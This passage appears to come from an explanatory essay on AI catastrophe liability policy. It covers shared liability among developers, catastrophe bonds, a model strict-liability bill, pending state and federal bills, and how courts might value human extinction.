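Suppose the other companies could together pay $380 billion. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, victims would get $400 billion instead of $20 billion. The developer at fault would be no more careful, since it would still lose only its own $20 billion. But its rivals would have a reason to watch it. If its models had a 1% yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, a precaution that halved the risk would save the rivals a total of $1.9 billion a year. If the precaution cost $1 billion, they would gain by paying for it themselves.

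A rival that owed a fifth of the shared bill would save only $380 million, so it wouldn't on its own pay for the precaution. The companies would need an agreement, and Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law if necessary. They would also need to know what was happening inside each other's laboratories, which competitors usually try to hide.

Sharing the bill among companies could make each one less careful if it expected the others to rescue it. Friedman's main remedy is to make the others pay only after the company at fault has run out of money. He also considers keeping a bankrupt developer in business if it is close to an important safety discovery, or if a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. That might be wise, but somebody would have to decide which developers deserved to be saved.

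The formula for shares has a weakness too. Computing power and revenue mostly measure a company's size, so a large, careful company might owe more than a small, reckless one. Friedman also admits that his scheme depends on the underlying liability law. If courts rarely hold the first developer responsible, its rivals have little reason to worry about owing a share.

### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests adapting the bonds used to insure against hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and a developer would pay them a high rate of interest. If an AI catastrophe met conditions written into the bond, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money.

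The conditions for payment could be a court's award of damages, industry-wide losses above a certain amount, or some measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set quantity of resources. A court's award is more accurate but could take years. A measurable event allows faster payment, but somebody has to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.

The interest rate would depend on an independent index of each developer's precautions, so that safer developers would pay less. Reti and Weil think investors would want 10% to 14% a year on a bond with an expected annual loss of 2%, because the risk is new and hard to estimate. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years.

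Even $5 billion is only about half a percent of the $980 billion that the developer in the example couldn't pay. The bonds might do more good by making developers submit to audits and by putting a public price on the risk. Reti and Weil think that if no investors wanted the bonds at a plausible price, it would suggest the danger was greater than regulators had assumed.

But the market price can't include the danger of extinction. Extinction would kill investors whether or not they owned the bond, so they won't ask for more interest to cover that risk. Reti and Weil expect better safety practices to reduce the risk of extinction as well. Whether those practices would do so depends on the index, and therefore on the judgment of its designers.

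### A model bill, and no enacted law

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for legislators to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm could come from one event or build up over twelve months. The bill covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

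Under the bill, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, and they could collect the whole award from any developer that had helped build the model. A developer that let people download its model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified it. The bill would also cancel contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability.

This would help the victims of a $5 billion disaster, because the $20 billion developer could pay them. It would do much less about a $1 trillion disaster. The Future of Life Institute's list of key provisions (2026) includes no compulsory insurance, so the developer could still lose no more than it owned. The bill also wouldn't reach most near misses, since it applies only after a catastrophe. Although the bill doesn't specify what a model should aim for, its drafters had to decide which harms were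 bad enough to count. The bill treats 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage as equivalent for this purpose.

No legislature appears to have enacted any of these proposals for AI. A New York bill would make developers of large models strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the models, but it was still in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, Illinois senators have considered a bill that would instead protect developers from liability for mass deaths or $1 billion of damage if they published safety plans and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it.

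Senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability in September 2026, as Grande (2026) reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Senators were also negotiating legislation that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters gave it little chance of becoming law in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), and could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

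### Putting a figure on extinction

To charge a developer for risking human extinction, somebody has to decide how bad extinction would be. Existing American law could lead to the absurd answer that the damages are zero. In almost every state, survivors can claim for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can claim for the value of the dead person's life to that person. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, there would be no survivors, medical bills or suffering. Weil doubts that courts would apply this reasoning literally, but he wants legislators to change the rule.

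He suggests using the figure of about $10 million per life that American regulators use to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. For the eight billion people now alive, that comes to $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then cost a developer $80 billion, four times what the developer in the example is worth. Even if a near miss were certain to come first, that developer could pay in full only for a chance of one in four million or less.

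The $10 million figure comes from Americans' willingness to pay for small reductions in their own risk. People in poorer countries can't afford to pay as much, so the same method would assign their lives a lower value, which many people would find unjust. The figure also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Trout proposes that a government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, but its officials would face the same questions.

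Whether the law counts future people would affect what developers do. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. If the law counts only people now alive, at $10 million each, that chance costs the developer $80 million, and it won't spend the money. If the law also counts future people, and there would be a thousand times as many of them, the cost rises to about $80 billion. The developer can't pay that much, but it would spend $1 billion to avoid losing everything it has.
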